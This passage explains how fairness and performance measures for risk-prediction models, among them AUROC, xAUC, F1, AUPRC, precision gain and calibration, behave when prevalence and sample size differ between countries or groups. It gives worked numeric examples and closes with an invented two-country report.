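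The remedy is to calculate AUROC separately in each country. This is enough if each country uses the model only on its own people, but not if the model ranks people from several countries on one list, for example to allocate a scarce treatment. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing groups' AUROCs ignores how the model ranks members of one group against members of another.

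Kallus and Zhou measure this with xAUC, the chance that a positive case from one group scores above a negative case from another. They trained a model on COMPAS data to score defendants, with a higher score meaning a lower risk of violent reoffending. AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a white defendant who violently reoffended only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

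An xAUC gap doesn't prove that a model is unfair, because differences in prevalence also produce one. In the two-country example, a sick person from A always ranks above a healthy person from B, and a sick person from B never ranks above a healthy person from A. This is the largest possible gap, even though the predicted risks match the actual frequencies in both countries.

### F1 gaps without gaps in error rates

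F1 depends on prevalence, so it can differ between countries where the model makes errors at the same rates. Suppose a model that detects whether students are alone has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both Mongolia and the UK. The share of "alone" reports is 25% in Mongolia and 69% in the UK, which gives these scores:

| Class of interest | F1, Mongolia | F1, UK |
|---|---|---|
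| "Alone" | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| "Not alone" | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The model seems to favor the UK in the first row and Mongolia in the second, though its predictions are the same in both. Van Calster and colleagues list this dependence on the choice of label among their reasons for rejecting F1. The model would have to find 99.5% of the Mongolian students who are alone for Mongolia's F1 in the first row to equal the UK's at the same false positive rate.

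The activity study has the same problem with twelve classes. Assi and colleagues report what a model would score in each country by always predicting the most common activity. The table compares this baseline with their random forests for new people:

| Country | F1, baseline | F1, model | Gain in F1 | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
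| Mongolia | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| UK | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Paraguay | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

If the most common activity makes up a fraction *m* of the reports, the baseline's weighted F1 is 2m² / (1 + m). This score is higher in Mongolia, where *m* is about 43%, than in Italy, where *m* is about 34%. The baseline's AUROC is 0.50 everywhere because it gives every report the same score, so every pair of reports is tied.

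Mongolia has the second-highest F1 but ties with Denmark for the smallest gain over the baseline. Subtracting a baseline is only a rough correction because the gain depends on which baseline is used. For example, guessing activities at random in proportion to their frequency scores 0.23 in Mongolia, and using that score as the baseline raises the country's gain to 0.10.

AUROC is easier to compare, but the version in this table also depends partly on the mix of activities. It weights each activity by its frequency, so a model that is better at recognizing sleep than study scores higher in a country where students report more sleep, even if it recognizes each activity equally well in every country. An unweighted average over the activities avoids this.

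### AUPRC and the country with more cases

McDermott and colleagues, who reject the common advice to use AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) whenever a class is rare, argue that it can also favor groups in which positive cases are more common. They begin with a formula that resembles the one for AUROC:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × average of [FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

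Both averages use the score of each positive case as the threshold *t*. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that threshold, and P(score > t) is the share of all cases that score higher. AUPRC divides the false positive rate by this share, so false positives count for more near the top of the ranking, where the share is small.

Here is a ranking of ten people. The top five come from country A and the bottom five from country B, and the sick people are in places 2, 4 and 8. AUPRC is the average precision at those three places:

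| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.619 | 0.458 |
| After swapping places 1 and 2, both from A | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| After swapping places 7 and 8, both from B | 0.667 | 0.476 |

Each swap corrects one mistake, and AUROC rises equally. AUPRC rises about nine times as much for the correction in A.

McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting version of this result for two groups. Suppose the model's predicted risks are exactly right in the group with lower prevalence. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable correction for AUPRC involves two people from the other group approaches one. This happens because a well-calibrated model gives low scores where the disease is rare, so people from that group seldom appear near the top of the ranking. The theorem doesn't give the difference in prevalence at which this starts to matter.

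The team also simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an overall AUROC of about 0.85. In the first test, they repeatedly made whichever correction most improved the chosen measure. In the second, they made 15 random changes to the ranking at each step and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups together. Choosing by AUPRC mainly improved the group with higher prevalence, and in the second test the other group's AUROC fell. Each group had only 200 people in the first test and 100 in the second, so the group with 1% prevalence typically had one or two positive cases.

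Results on real data were mixed. The team trained many XGBoost models on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and intensive care patients, and divided each dataset by sex and by race. They then tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favor the group with higher prevalence more than models with a high overall AUROC did. They found no consistent pattern where the groups' prevalences were similar, but where prevalences differed more, AUPRC tended to favor the group with higher prevalence. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence. That correlation is strong, but it is based on only eight points, and none of the real differences was close to the fivefold one in the simulations.

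### The case for measuring precision

A good argument for measures based on precision is that prevalence affects how people experience a model. If a warning is right 80% of the time in one country and 20% in another, people in the second country have much less reason to trust it, even if the model's AUROC is the same in both.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, therefore calls AUPRC far more informative than AUROC when a disease is rare. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* gives an example with HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The models had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 but AUPRCs of only 0.41 to 0.45, compared with 0.21 for random guessing. At the default threshold, they found only 7% to 8% of the positive cases.

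This example is a good reason to report results at the threshold people will use, but a weaker reason to use AUPRC, because the low recall depends on the threshold and AUPRC averages over all thresholds. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for tasks where false alarms must stay rare. It rejects AUPRC because it measures the best precision at each level of recall instead of the best recall at each permitted share of false alarms.

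AUPRC is also hard to compare across countries because its baseline, the score expected from random guessing, equals the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.40 is twice the baseline where prevalence is 20% and eight times the baseline where it is 5%. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia*, a study in several countries, used AUPRC because few women had serious complications, and compared it with this baseline.

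*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) instead uses precision-recall-gain curves for rare classes. These rescale precision so that it is 0 for random guessing and 1 when every flag is right. If π is the prevalence,

precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision]

Substituting the formula for precision reduces precision gain to 1 − f/r, where *f* is the false positive rate and *r* is recall. A model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% therefore has a precision gain of 0.875 in every country. The rescaled recall still depends on prevalence, so the area under the curve is not completely comparable across countries. In their paper on *meval*, a software package for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) add that the area is often undefined in small samples with few positive cases, which are usual in a small country.

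The objection by McDermott and colleagues applies mainly to choosing one model by its overall AUPRC. It doesn't apply to reporting precision separately in each country, and they encourage researchers to report several measures. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, uses AUROC to judge the ranking as a whole and AUPRC to judge the patients ranked highest.

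### Which fairness measures stay stable?

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined how six common measures of the gap between two groups change with the proportions of classes and groups. They listed all 553,270,671 possible outcomes of a yes-or-no test of 56 cases and compared the measures' values across them.

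| Measure | What it compares between groups | Behavior when classes are uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | Share of correct labels | Most stable |
| Statistical parity | Share of people flagged | Most stable |
| Equal opportunity | Recall | Few possible values, or undefined, when positives are scarce |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Few possible values, or undefined, when negatives are scarce |
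| Positive predictive parity | Share of flags that are right | Least stable |
| Negative predictive parity | Share of negative labels that are right | Least stable |

Class proportions affected all six measures to some degree. The two measures of predictive parity also became lopsided when one group was much larger than the other.

The team found similar patterns when they trained six kinds of model to predict high incomes, using samples of 1,100 people from a census dataset, and compared the results for women and men. At the most extreme setting, 1% of people had high incomes, so the third of the sample used for testing contained about four high earners, or two of each sex. Recall for women could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Both sexes always had the same share of high earners, so this experiment can't show what happens when prevalence differs between countries.

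Stability alone does not justify choosing a measure. Suppose an activity makes up 1% of reports in both Italy and Paraguay. In Italy a model finds 80% of these reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and in Paraguay it never predicts the activity. Its accuracy is 98.8% in Italy and 99.0% in Paraguay, and it flags 1.8% and 0% of all reports. Accuracy and the share flagged, the two stable measures, each differ by less than two points between the countries, while recall differs by 80 points. They are stable partly because they barely respond to a rare class. The analysis also treats every possible test result as equally likely, including results far worse than any usable model would produce.

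### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Two countries can have the same AUROC, and a model can predict risks correctly in both, while its recall still differs greatly between them. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* gives an example with prevalences of two thirds and one third. To put numbers on such a case, suppose the AUROC is 0.80 in both countries and the log-odds of disease follow bell curves of equal spread. If doctors flag everyone with a risk above 50%, the results are:

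| Prevalence | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.80 | 88% | 49% |
| 33% | 0.80 | 51% | 12% |

A shared threshold flags a larger share of people both with and without a disease in countries where the disease is more common, as with the COVID-19 patients in Vietnam and England. The threshold therefore falls at a different point on each country's ROC curve.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this conflict is general. Let *y* be the average predicted risk of people with the disease and *x* the average for people without it, and suppose both are the same in every country. If the predictions are calibrated, they average out to the prevalence:

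π = π y + (1 − π) x, which gives π (1 − y) = (1 − π) x

Two different values of π can satisfy this only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. So if an imperfect model is calibrated in both countries, the average score for sick people, healthy people or both must differ between the countries.

Sutariya and Petersen found that, at one threshold, the share of sick patients whom their chest X-ray model recognized as sick differed between racial groups, although AUROC did not differ significantly. The groups' ROC curves were similar, but the threshold put the groups at different points on those curves.

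AUROC can't detect bad calibration either. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged. If a model did this only in country B, B's AUROC would stay the same, but doctors there would flag almost nobody. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with actual frequencies, and suggest separate plots for subgroups as one way to check fairness.

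Correcting calibration and evening out error rates require different changes. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a fairness audit on synthetic patient data. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group separately produced better probabilities but reduced the gap in only 19 runs.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups, because some groups contain more people who are hard to classify. Recall and false positive rates match automatically in one simple case, when a disease looks the same in every group, only its prevalence differs, and the model does not use the group as an input.

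Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison. To check whether age explains Denmark's score in the phone study, a researcher could reweight the data from all countries so that its age distribution matches Denmark's, then compare the score on that data with Denmark's actual score. If the two scores match, age can account for the difference.

If a model does badly on older students, reweighting can't show whether this is because their activities are harder to predict or because the training data included few of them. So even when reweighting seems to explain a country's low score, it doesn't show that the score is acceptable.

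### How small samples hide and create gaps

A test in a small country may include very few positive cases. Suppose a model's true recall is 80% everywhere, and the test in a small country has 20 positive cases. There is a 20% chance that measured recall there will be 70% or less, which would look like a gap of at least ten points. If true recall there is only 65%, there is still a 12% chance that measured recall will be 80% or more, which would hide the 15-point gap.

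Roy and colleagues stress that the number of positive cases determines how precisely recall can be estimated. A country needs about 140 positive cases for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, even if recall elsewhere is known exactly. At a prevalence of 1%, that requires about 14,000 independent reports. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the number of significant results for each way of grouping patients had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. An audit may therefore find no gap only because the group was too small.

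Two case studies in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* show how group size affects fairness comparisons. One predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia, using 4,652 records. The researchers compared only groups with at least 100 people in the test data, but the uncertainty still made reliable statements about fairness almost impossible. The other predicted depression from a national register and included only groups of at least 2,000 people. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and the researchers could draw firmer conclusions. They argue that including enough people from each group matters at least as much in the test data as in the training data.

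Some measures are also biased against small groups. The usual calibration error counts chance gaps between predicted and actual frequencies as errors, and these gaps tend to be larger in small samples. If predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted into ten ranges, a perfectly calibrated model gets an error of about 0.07 for a country with 200 people in the data and 0.007 for one with 20,000. This tenfold difference is due only to sample size. Corrected versions of the measure reduce the bias.

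Worst-country performance is also distorted by sampling error. If a model has the same true AUROC in five countries and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.06 below the true value on average. When sample sizes differ, the lowest score is more likely to come from a country with a small sample by chance. Sutariya and Petersen's software gives a confidence interval for each group and applies a stricter test of significance when researchers compare many groups.

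### A report for two countries

Here is an invented report for a model that flags people whose predicted risk of an infection is at least 40%. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,000 | 200 |
| Infected | 800 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| AUROC within the country | 0.88 (0.87 to 0.90) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.95) |
| Recall | 640 of 800: 80% (77% to 83%) | 20 of 40: 50% (35% to 65%) |
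| False positive rate | 240 of 1,200: 20% (18% to 22%) | 8 of 160: 5% (3% to 10%) |
| Precision | 640 of 880: 73% (70% to 76%) | 20 of 28: 71% (53% to 85%) |
| Average predicted risk | 40% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 from flagging everyone | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Net benefit | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, is the number of infections found minus a penalty for false alarms, divided by the number of people tested. At a threshold of 40%, the penalty for each false alarm is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the value of finding an infection. The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so the figures for A and B are not directly comparable. The figures do show that in each country the model is more useful than flagging everyone or no one, since neither strategy scores above zero.

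The clearest difference is in recall, where the gap of 30 points (95% interval about 15 to 45) is unlikely to be due to chance. Measured precision is almost equal, but only 28 people were flagged in B, so its precision could be anywhere from 20 points lower than A's to 12 points higher. F1 is higher in A, but the gain over flagging everyone is larger in B.

The model may also underestimate risk in B, where it predicts 16% on average and 20% of people are infected. With 200 people, the 95% interval for the true prevalence is 15% to 26%, so the average alone can't show whether the model underestimates risk.

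Because the AUROCs are similar, a different threshold could probably close much of the gap in recall. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread and the model does underestimate risk in B, correcting the predictions would raise recall there to about 60%. Reaching 80% would require flagging everyone in B with a true risk above 20%, while the threshold in A stays at 40%. False alarms in B would rise from 8 to 32. A person with a 30% risk would then get a warning in B but not in A, so equalizing recall would mean treating people with the same risk differently.
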